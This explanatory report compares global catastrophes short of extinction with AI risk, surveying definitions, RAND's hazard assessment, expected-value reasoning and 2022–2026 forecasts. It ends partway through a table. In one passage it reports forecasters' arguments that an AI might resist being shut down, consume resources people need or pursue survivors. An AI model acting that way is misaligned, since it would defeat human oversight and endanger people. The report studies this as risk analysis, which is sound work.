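# Global catastrophes short of extinction: how to rank them alongside AI risk, and which warning signs to watch

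## What is a global catastrophe short of extinction?

A global catastrophe is an event that does severe harm across the whole world. Many analysts reserve the term for events that kill at least 10% of humanity, which today means about 800 million people. A nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a supervolcano eruption could kill that many people and still fall short of human extinction, leaving billions alive. Philosophers, risk analysts and forecasters have studied global catastrophes and extinction together since the early 2000s, and in the past decade much of their attention has moved to artificial intelligence (AI).

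Deaths are only one measure of a global catastrophe. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US government, uses four: deaths, damage to ecosystems, instability in government and the economy, and loss of "human capability", such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings. It includes the other three because a disaster could kill comparatively few people and still bring civil society to a halt.

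### Existential catastrophe, collapse and lock-in

An existential catastrophe is extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. The essay *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* takes this idea from the philosopher Toby Ord, along with his term "failed continuation", which covers cases where people survive but permanently lose most of that potential. The two main forms of failed continuation are a collapse from which humanity never recovers and a dystopia that never ends.

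Collapse here means the breakdown of government, trade and industry over most of the world. Willis and colleagues write that a catastrophe could cause collapse, and that collapse could then lead to extinction, since a collapsed society could no longer deflect an asteroid and its survivors might still hold nuclear material or dangerous pathogens. Lock-in is a state of the world that becomes permanent or nearly so. The usual example is a global dictatorship that nobody can overthrow.

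Global and existential catastrophes overlap, but neither category contains the other. A pandemic that killed 15% of humanity, some 1.2 billion people, would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors restored trade, industry and government within a few decades. If a regime took control of every country with little bloodshed and never lost it, that would be an existential catastrophe, but not a global one under a definition that counts only deaths and economic damage. Ord also imagines dystopias that their inhabitants want, such as a world that commits itself forever to a single fundamentalist religion, where nobody would notice that anything had gone wrong. A nuclear war that permanently reduced the survivors to subsistence would belong in both categories, as would extinction.

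Some researchers count humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain, because so small a group might not last. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that humanity must end eventually, if only with the heat death of the universe, and that replacement by an equally intelligent and sentient successor need not be a loss. On this account, analysts fear the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth.

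Permanence is harder to judge than extinction because nobody can observe it at the time. Greaves gives the example of a worldwide totalitarian takeover made possible by AI. If an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact destroys most of the future's value, people living just after the takeover cannot know whether they have suffered one, since the regime might fall in fifty years. Another definition judges the event by the prospects it leaves behind. A takeover that looked almost certain to last would then count as existential when it happened, even if the regime later fell. This definition suits planning better because planners have only probabilities to work with. It also makes the difference between a survivable catastrophe and an existential one a matter of degree, which depends on the chance that the survivors never recover.

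Willis and colleagues have medium confidence in researchers' understanding of recovery from catastrophes, because history offers some cases. They have low confidence in researchers' understanding of how a catastrophe might lead to collapse or extinction, and of whether people would recover from a collapse.

US law defines existential risk more narrowly than Ord and Greaves do. The U.S. Code limits "existential risk" to outcomes that would result in human extinction, and uses "global catastrophic risk" for events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide. A permanent world dictatorship, which Ord and Greaves count as an existential catastrophe, would therefore be a global catastrophic risk under the statute.

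### How far apart the numerical thresholds lie

The legal wording sets no numerical threshold, but researchers need one to measure or forecast global catastrophes, and they have chosen very different ones. In 2008 Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited an early book on the subject, wrote that 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would count as a global catastrophe and that 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in losses would not. They deliberately left it vague where between these the threshold lies.

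Two recent surveys of AI experts use other thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills over 10% of the world's population within five years, and also has a threshold for a much smaller "AI-driven harm event". In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause harm at five levels of severity, the highest being "catastrophic".

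| Term and source | Deaths | Or losses of | Deaths as a share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe (Forecasting Research Institute) | about 800 million | no money threshold | 10% |
| Global catastrophe (Bostrom and Ćirković) | 10 million | $10 trillion | about 0.1% |
| Catastrophic harm (Saeri and colleagues) | more than 1 million | more than $100 billion | about 0.01% |
| AI-driven harm event (Forecasting Research Institute) | at least 50 | $100 billion | close to zero |

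The death toll in the top row is 800 times that of the experts' "catastrophic" level and 16 million times that of the harm event. The influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 killed well over 10 million people, but far less than a tenth of those then alive.

When a definition can be met by either deaths or financial damage, the financial threshold is often easier to reach. Bostrom and Ćirković's two figures work out at $1 million of damage per death, compared with $100,000 for Saeri and colleagues and $2 billion for the harm event. A loss of $100 billion is large but would hardly end civilisation. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the FBI reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025 alone. Willis and colleagues note that a nuclear war could destroy hundreds of trillions of dollars of value. A single cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would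 meet the financial test for "catastrophic" harm in one survey but come nowhere near the 10% test in the other.

The experts' scale also mixes kinds of harm. The full version, published by the research group MIT FutureTech, lists ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms, and respondents had to use the highest level reached in any category. The top level includes "authoritarian lock-in" and threats to humanity's existence as well as the $100 billion loss. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these anchors may not be equivalent, and suggest that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The scale has no level for financial losses between $10 billion, where "severe" ends, and $100 billion, where "catastrophic" begins.

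Comparing the probabilities from such surveys therefore doesn't show which panel is more worried. But every event that kills 800 million people also kills at least a million, so for the same cause and the same years, a coherent estimate for the higher threshold can't exceed the estimate for the lower one. The definitions don't determine how much lower the true figure is.

How quickly the harm occurs also matters. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, yet neither is listed as a global catastrophe. Willis and colleagues infer that the threshold of 10 million deaths is tacitly meant for new and sudden events. They find that too narrow because it would leave out slow damage from climate change or from the gradual spread of AI through critical infrastructure, so they include such processes in their own assessment.

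### The six hazards in RAND's assessment

That assessment stems from the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the source of the legal definitions above. The law requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to give Congress expert estimates of catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, first within a year and then every ten years. The department and its emergency agency, FEMA, asked a research centre that RAND runs for them for the assessment. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes.

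| Hazard | Likelihood, according to Willis and colleagues | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Increasing, but with little confidence |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to above 80% | Increasing |
| Pandemics | Natural outbreaks will increase; little evidence on laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens | Increasing |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Increasing |
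| Asteroids and comets | Object 3 km wide: about once in 10 million years | Constant or decreasing |
| Supervolcanoes | About once in 15,000 years | Constant |

Only the hazards that people create or make worse appear to be rising. For the two purely natural hazards, the geological and astronomical record allows a rough answer to the question Congress asked. The chance over 30 years is about 0.2% for a supereruption and about three in a million for an impact by a 3 km object. No such record exists for a war between today's nuclear powers or for advanced AI, which is the main reason Willis and colleagues chose not to centre their work on probabilities.

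They list AI risk as increasing in their summary of trends, but they also write that the uncertainties are too large to judge the change with any confidence. AI differs in kind from the other five risks because it has no physical force of its own. On their account, it does harm mainly by amplifying other dangers, as when a malicious person uses it to design a pathogen or a faulty system misleads a military commander. The evidence behind these judgements is old by the standards of the field, since the team searched the databases on September 11, 2023, before developers had released most of the AI systems now in use.

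### Expected value and the next dollar

Analysts often use expected value to compare hazards that differ in both likelihood and severity. They multiply the probability of each outcome by how good or bad it would be, then add up the results. For a single hazard with probability *p* and loss *L*, the expected loss is *p × L*.

Suppose risk A has a 1% chance of killing 800 million people, after which civilisation recovers, and risk B has a 0.05% chance of killing everyone. Counting only people alive today, A is worse, with 8 million expected deaths against roughly 4 million. B is worse if future generations count. Willis and colleagues cite an estimate that, under certain assumptions, perhaps 80 trillion people are still to come, and a 0.05% chance of losing them all is an expected loss of 40 billion lives. But if A's survivors had a 5% chance of never recovering, with the same future lost,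 A would be about as bad as B.

This problem comes up constantly with real hazards, because the more likely events tend to be less severe. An analyst writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy judged extinction to be much less likely than other global catastrophes for every risk they knew of, except possibly advanced AI.

Not everyone accepts expected value as a guide here. The political scientist Joseph Nye objected that adding up the welfare of everyone who might ever live creates a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". Others hold that people owe more to those who are already suffering, or to their own communities, than to a remote possibility. Willis and colleagues report these objections and the reply that moral theories without expected value often give little help in deciding which policy should come first. A more practical worry is that an expected value is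 only as reliable as the probability used to calculate it, and for AI, war and engineered pandemics that probability is mostly opinion.

Expected loss measures the total importance of a risk, but a funder also needs to know how much the next dollar would reduce that loss. This depends on what others have already paid for and on whether anything works. Suppose a well-funded risk has an expected loss of 8 million lives, and another $10 million would lower it by one part in 100,000, saving 80 lives in expectation. If a neglected risk has an expected loss of only 2 million lives, but the same sum would lower it by one part in 10,000, the money would save 200. The options for supervolcanoes are limited, since Willis and colleagues know of no credible way to prevent an eruption, though evacuation and other preparations could reduce the deaths.

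Official guidance does not always distinguish between the expected harm from a risk and how much spending would reduce it. Saeri and colleagues describe ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, as advising organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. That rule gives the best result if each doubling of spending removes the same share of the harm from every risk. It can go badly wrong if cheap measures greatly reduce one risk while even expensive measures do little about another. Funders seldom know which case applies. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, wrote that it did not have a strong understanding of how additional funding would reduce global catastrophic risks.

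If someone can fund or study only a few dangers, how much money or attention should they give to catastrophes that humanity would survive, compared with extinction and AI? Which signs would show in time that one of these survivable catastrophes is approaching?

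## How likely are such catastrophes, and how much of the risk comes from AI?

Three projects published probabilities of AI catastrophe in 2026, and their estimates differ widely. A panel of AI experts put the chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, and a group of four AI models put it at 0.47%. The 272 experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave each of 18 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm over almost the same years. Much of the gap comes from what each project counts as a catastrophe, and the rest comes from who answered and how the researchers combined the answers.

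### The chance that a tenth of humanity dies

Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The Institute asks many of the same questions of the general public and of superforecasters, people who have predicted unusually accurately in forecasting tournaments.

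In the panel's ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely a global catastrophe is, using its threshold of 10% of humanity killed within five years. Respondents gave separate probabilities for a catastrophe from any cause and for one directly caused by AI. They also answered for two hypothetical scenarios. In the "slow" scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

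The Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to AI models in September 2026, when it launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). The Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that AIRO uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of model ability, with one model from each family. The first four were Opus 5, Fable 5.1, GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The models repeat this process weekly, according to the Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The headline figure is the unweighted median of the four forecasts.

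| Median forecast of a catastrophe killing 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI: panel's experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Caused by AI: panel's experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Caused by AI: panel's experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Caused by AI: four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Any cause: panel's experts | – | 4.2% | 10% |
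| Any cause: four AI models | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

The experts' and models' estimates for 2030 are close, but the models' estimate for 2050 is three times the experts'. The timing of the risk also differs. The experts' medians imply a fairly steady risk from AI of between 0.06 and 0.09 percentage points a year for the rest of the century. The models' estimate for the twelve months after September 2026 is only 0.01%, but their later estimates imply almost 0.3 points a year between 2030 and 2050 and less than half that afterwards.

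The models disagreed somewhat, which the median doesn't show. For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. The median of 6% is the average of the middle two estimates, so the other two models both gave between 4.5% and 7.5%, broadly similar to GPT-6 Astra and well above Opus 5. The agreement among these three is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI and Anthropic made all four models, which probably learned from much of the same text, and a model that searches the web can find the expert panel's results before it answers.

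Both projects find that more capable AI means more risk, but AIRO tests a much smaller change in capability than the panel does. For AIRO, each model predicts the top score on the Epoch index six months ahead, then assumes that the score will be at the 75th percentile of that prediction. In September, the forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high under this assumption, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. In the panel's scenarios, moving from slow to rapid progress multiplies the experts' forecast by five for 2050 and 2100, and by about twelve for 2030.

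Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed in their written explanations that faster progress is riskier because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

The experts' overall figure of 2% by 2050 is closer to their slow-progress figure than to their rapid-progress one, which suggests that most of them don't expect the rapid scenario. Their answers on timing are consistent with this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected that by 2050 more than half the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed.

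### Smaller disasters

Forecasters think a smaller AI disaster is much more likely. In the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, ahead of transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

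Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance of this event by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031, but only "conditional on a major AI-driven harm event occurring", and the Forecasting Research Institute gives no deadline for that condition. If it means an event by 2050, which the experts gave a 62% chance, then their overall chance of an event is about 31% by 2035 (0.62 × 0.5) and about 16% by 2031. If it means an event at any time, the chance of meeting the condition is between 62% and 100%, so the overall chance is between 31% and 50% by 2035 and between 16% and 25% by 2031. All these figures are rough, because the product of two medians need not be the median of the products.

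Saeri and colleagues asked experts about disasters of intermediate size. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. In September 2025, each expert spread 100 percentage points over the five levels of severity for each AI risk they knew about. In October and again in November, the experts saw histograms of the group's answers along with the written arguments, and could change their own answers. Of the 272 experts who took part, 214 completed all three rounds. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

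The experts rated every risk under two assumptions about the five years to 2030. The MIT team's own summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, defines "business as usual" as a world where organisations and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI. Under that assumption, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design, followed by 21% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks.

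Under "pragmatic mitigations", where organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts, both fell to about 12%. The risk from competition between AI developers fell further, from 16.6% to 7%. Five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%. The experts received no list of specific policies, so each may have had different safeguards in mind.

### Why the estimates differ

Most of the gap between 0.3% and 21.5% comes from the difference in thresholds, since the panel counts only disasters that kill about 800 million people, while the Delphi study counts those that kill a million or more. For example, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) counted four pandemics in the past 100 years that killed at least a million people, adjusted for population growth. That is a rate of 4% a year, so the chance of at least one in a decade is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 33.5%. Over 75 years, the same rate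 would give about 95%. But superforecasters put the chance of a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at under 2%.

The panel's smaller disaster is a fairer comparison for the Delphi results because it has the same $100 billion threshold for damage. The panel's answers imply a 16% to 25% chance of such a disaster by 2031, and the Delphi study's highest figure for a single risk is 21.5% by 2030, so the two groups no longer look far apart. The match is still imperfect because 50 deaths are enough to count as the panel's disaster, while the Delphi scale includes harms that involve no deaths or financial losses, such as the collapse of democratic norms or privacy.

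The Delphi experts may nevertheless be the more pessimistic group, because their 21.5% figure covers only one of 24 risks. They rated each risk separately, and nobody asked them for the chance that at least one would turn catastrophic. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, that combined chance would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but the risks overlap heavily. A terrorist attack with a pathogen that an AI system helped to design could count under dangerous capabilities, weapons and perhaps competition between developers. If every catastrophe belonged to all the categories, the combined chance would be no higher than the largest single figure. Saeri and colleagues expect the outcomes to be correlated and warn readers not to infer a high combined probability from the 18 results.

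The two studies also differ in that the panel reports medians, while Saeri and colleagues report means. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 91%, the median is 1% and the mean is 10%. Opinions about extreme risks tend to be lopsided in this way, and the Delphi experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophic outcomes are.

The Delphi study recruited people who work on AI risk. To qualify, they needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk, and some nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may worry more than other AI experts, and that they have no record as forecasters. But a broader sample would not necessarily be more accurate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned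 about catastrophic risks. This could mean that learning the arguments makes people worry, or that worried people are more likely to learn the arguments.

People who distrust a survey's premise may not answer it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports on a poll of AI researchers in which half of the respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 people invited, but declined after reading the questions because he thought they promoted the idea of an existential threat.

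An estimate from one well-placed person can be far from any panel's median. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports one such estimate, which the researcher gave after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. A researcher at a leading AI company may know things that outsiders don't, but the estimate is also newsworthy partly because it is high, whereas a panel's median includes estimates that nobody would report.

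Small changes in wording can alter what a forecast means. In January 2025, the forecast on the website Metaculus for the question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* was 80%. The expert panel's forecast was 62% by 2050, but its question required $100 billion of damage, while the Metaculus question required only $1 billion. The definition of damage also matters. A comment on *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a comparison of such forecasts, raised the case of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose sudden popularity had cut the value of technology shares by about $1 trillion. The comparison's author replied that two of the questions did not explicitly exclude such a loss, though the people who wrote them had probably meant something more direct.

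In an early wave, the Institute asked the expert panel what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The Institute's report first presented this as the chance of rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that a reader objected and the Institute corrected the text. That chance could differ from 23%, because an expert who was sure that progress would fall short of the scenario could still have expected 23% of colleagues to choose it.

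The thresholds above don't capture political damage well, so the ninth wave included a separate question about it. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, are authoritarian on the Institute's index, and the median expert expects about two to be authoritarian in 2040. If AI progress is rapid, however, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will have become authoritarian by then. That is many times the chance the panel gives to mass death from AI, although an authoritarian government in 2040 might not last.

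### Catastrophe and extinction in the 2022 tournament

The 2026 surveys provide little evidence on how often an AI catastrophe would leave survivors. The best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts over four stages. They finished a month before the release of ChatGPT.

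Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, reports separate forecasts for catastrophe, defined by the usual 10% threshold, and for extinction, which the tournament defined as a population below 5,000. The last column of the table shows the ratio of the two forecasts.

| Cause, by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction | Catastrophe ÷ extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (AI experts) | 12% | 3% | 4 |
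| AI (superforecasters) | 2.13% | 0.38% | about 6 |
| Nuclear weapons (superforecasters) | 4% | 0.074% | about 54 |
| Pathogens (superforecasters) | 1.8% | 0.012% | about 150 |
| All causes (superforecasters) | 9.05% | 1% | about 9 |

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but they thought extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. Their estimates imply that roughly one in six AI catastrophes would kill almost everyone, compared with one in 54 nuclear catastrophes. The AI experts' estimates imply one in four for AI. Both groups therefore expected most AI catastrophes to fall short of extinction, especially in the near term. For 2030, the superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe 100 times as likely as extinction from AI, and the experts thought it about 17 times as likely.

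The reasons the teams recorded help explain why AI stands out. Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI system would gain little from the effort of reaching them. Others answered that an AI system might try to prevent people from shutting it down, or might use up resources that people need to survive. Unlike a virus or a nuclear war, which has no aims, an AI system might pursue the survivors if it had a reason to kill them.

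Forecasts of extinction also depended on how quickly AI advances. After the tournament, superforecasters raised their median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% on the assumption that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%.

In 2022, the tournament's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. In 2026, the expert panel put it at 5%, even though AI had advanced enormously in between. The estimates come from different groups, only 30 AI experts in 2022 and a much larger panel in 2026, so the drop doesn't show that experts became less worried.

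### How much of the total is due to AI?

In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert attributed 67% of the risk of catastrophe this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. The institute divided each respondent's probability of an AI catastrophe by the same person's probability of a catastrophe from any cause, then took the median of these ratios.

Other forecasts give rougher estimates of AI's share of the risk. It is about half in the panel's forecasts without a scenario (5% out of 10% by 2100), 65% in the four AI models' forecasts, and only 24% in the superforecasters' forecasts from 2022. The superforecasters attributed more of the extinction risk to AI, 38%, so in their forecasts AI's share is larger for the worse outcome. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) asks directly whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to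 a failure of AI. In October 2024 its forecasters put the probability at 30%, but with a range from 10% to 66.6%, which covers nearly every other estimate here.

Panellists who attributed a large share of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Those who attributed a small share to AI disagreed and saw nuclear war, pandemics and other hazards as substantial dangers in their own right. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) supports part of the first group's argument, describing AI as changing the speed, scale, complexity and interaction of existing risks, not simply adding a new kind of risk.

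The disagreement is partly about causes and partly about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. Suppose AI plays some part in eight out of ten possible catastrophes, but five of those eight would have happened without it. AI's share is 80% if one counts every catastrophe it was involved in, and 30% if one counts only those that would not have happened without it. The ninth wave's question covered catastrophes "directly caused by AI", and AIRO's covers those in which AI was the "proximate cause". Readers could disagree about whether either phrase includes a pandemic that terrorists started with a chatbot's help. The 30% is more useful for deciding what to prevent, because it is the share of the risk that would disappear if AI were made safe and everything else stayed the same.

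The panel's medians imply a risk of roughly 5% from causes other than AI, with or without a scenario for AI progress. Without a scenario, the median is 5% for AI and 10% for any cause, which leaves 5%. Under rapid progress, the medians are 10% and 15%, which again leaves 5%. Under slow progress, AI's 2% makes up 30% of the total, so the total is nearly 7% and the remainder just under 5%. Subtracting medians gives only an approximation, but the typical expert seems to treat AI as an addition to a fixed background of other dangers.

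That is surprising if AI strongly affects the other hazards. Rapid AI progress could make wars and pandemics more likely in ways that respondents don't class as direct causes, which should increase the remainder. It could also bring better vaccines and better warning of attacks, which should reduce it. Perhaps experts think these effects cancel out, or perhaps they gave little thought to the non-AI part of the question.

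### Which of these forecasts anyone can check

Some of the panel's forecasts concern figures that will soon be published. The median expert expects Americans to report $25 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2026 if AI progress is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI will publish the actual total, but the scenarios describe the state of AI in 2030, so nobody will know until then which forecast to score, and the forecast for the scenario that doesn't happen will never be scored.

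Very low probabilities are hard to test even after the deadline passes. In 2022 the superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a 0.01% chance, and the AI experts gave it 0.35%, 35 times as high. If no catastrophe happens by then, the superforecasters will have assigned 99.99% to the actual outcome and the experts 99.65%, so the evidence will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.003.

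The Delphi study makes a bolder prediction. If 18 risks each have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 and the other six at least 5%, the expected number of risks that turn catastrophic is at least 18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05, or 2.1, however strongly the risks are correlated. Five years without any such harm would be evidence against the experts' estimates, though weaker evidence if they expected several harms to arrive together or not at all. A million deaths can be counted, but people will struggle to agree on whether democratic norms or privacy have collapsed, because no official body decides that.

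For dates after 2030, the 2022 tournament used a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Forecasters predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored best. People with high scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for all AI experts. Hadshar concedes that this might justify giving more weight to the lower figures, but the evidence is thin. The top fifth was five people, and superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members had often discussed forecasts with one another.

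Good short-range forecasting doesn't establish that forecasts of such catastrophes are reliable either. The Forecasting Research Institute defends AIRO partly by pointing out that an AI model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. But the benchmark can score only questions whose outcomes are already known, and none of those questions was about the deaths of 800 million people.

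Arguing over near-term evidence has not so far brought people who are concerned about AI risk and those who are sceptical of it into agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants, in which the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions whose answers would bring their views closer, but the questions that would resolve by 2030 explained little of the gap. They disagreed mostly about how the world will change later in the century.

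In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that governments should not act on any forecast of extinction caused by AI. They accept that evidence of an existential risk might come too late, but argue that governments have to set priorities and that a 10% forecast would put AI at the top of the list whether or not it belonged there. Narayanan nevertheless co-wrote the expert panel's founding paper, whose forecasts mostly concern nearer and more measurable things, such as AI's share of electricity use in 2030.

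*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of Metaculus, argues that probabilities hold people to account because a record of them shows over time who predicts AI progress well. It recommends using them alongside scenario planning and forecasts in words. This defense works well for AI progress over the next few years, but the record will come too late to help with catastrophes by 2100. A government that plans around 2% or 12% today is choosing which group to trust. Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is weaker against a comparison of risks than against a single number. In 2022 the AI experts and the superforecasters disagreed about the chance of an AI catastrophe by a factor of almost six, yet both groups expected most such catastrophes to leave survivors.

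## How much worse is extinction than a catastrophe with survivors?

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare three outcomes, from best to worst: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asked which step down is bigger, from peace to the 99% war or from the 99% war to extinction. He expected most people to choose the first step, which accounts for nearly all the deaths, but he thought the second was much bigger.

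With today's population, the 99% war would kill about 7.9 billion people and leave 80 million. Extinction would add only those 80 million deaths, but nobody would be left to rebuild or to have descendants, who might otherwise have continued for millions of years. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad mentions other losses that don't depend on how many people would have lived later. Every culture and family would end, along with all art and science, and people's long-term projects would stay unfinished. Because of these losses, someone could think extinction is far worse than its death toll without believing that a world with more people is better. However, it is hard to say how many deaths such losses equal.

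### Bostrom's argument from future lives

The best-known case for putting extinction first is a calculation that Nick Bostrom published in 2013, which Thorstad (2023) sets out in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. It assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and keeps a population of one billion for another billion years. If each person lives for 100 years, that makes 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 100, or 10¹⁶, future lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸, or 100 million, lives in expectation. Bostrom calls this scenario conservative because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimate that a civilisation spread across the Milky Way could contain 10³⁶ lives.

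Bostrom concluded that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He called this rule "maxipok". With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, extinction is about 12.5 million times as bad as a catastrophe that kills 800 million people and ends in full recovery. A catastrophe that size would matter mostly because its survivors might never recover.

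The argument depends on four ethical assumptions, which Beckstead identifies and accepts in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*: that it is important that people exist in the future, that each further period of flourishing adds no less value than the one before, that future benefits should not be discounted, and that we should maximise expected value even in gambles with tiny probabilities and enormous stakes. Rejecting even one of them usually leads to a figure much smaller than 12.5 million.

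Some philosophers who accept the importance of future lives still reject maxipok. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a case in which terrorists have a 1% chance of killing everyone with advanced bioweapons this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also permanently lower the value of civilisation by 5%, through more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity. If survival without this government is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Following maxipok would still mean choosing the government, because the principle counts only the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

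Forethought argues that maxipok would be sound if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. Bostrom suggested that many reasonably good civilisations might gradually approach the best one. Forethought's counterexample is an immortal dictator, who could choose almost any society and might never care what is morally best. If many such intermediate futures are possible, some changes that everyone survives could matter as much as a change in the risk of extinction.

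### Counting only people alive today

If only people now alive matter, extinction is ten times as bad as a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, because it kills 8 billion people instead of 800 million. The smaller catastrophe then deserves equal weight if it is ten times as likely. For example, a 2% chance of losing a tenth of humanity and a 0.2% chance of losing everyone both mean 16 million expected deaths.

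The forecasts from the 2022 tournament show how this count affects the ranking of real hazards. The catastrophe forecasts included extinction, so the probability of a catastrophe with survivors is the catastrophe forecast minus the extinction forecast. For AI, the superforecasters' figures put this at 1.75%. The table assumes that a catastrophe with survivors kills exactly 10% of a population of 8 billion.

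| Cause, by 2100 | Expected deaths from extinction | Expected deaths from catastrophes with survivors |
|---|---|---|
| AI (AI experts) | 240 million | 72 million |
| AI (superforecasters) | 30 million | 14 million |
| Nuclear weapons (superforecasters) | 6 million | 31 million |
| Pathogens (superforecasters) | 1 million | 14 million |

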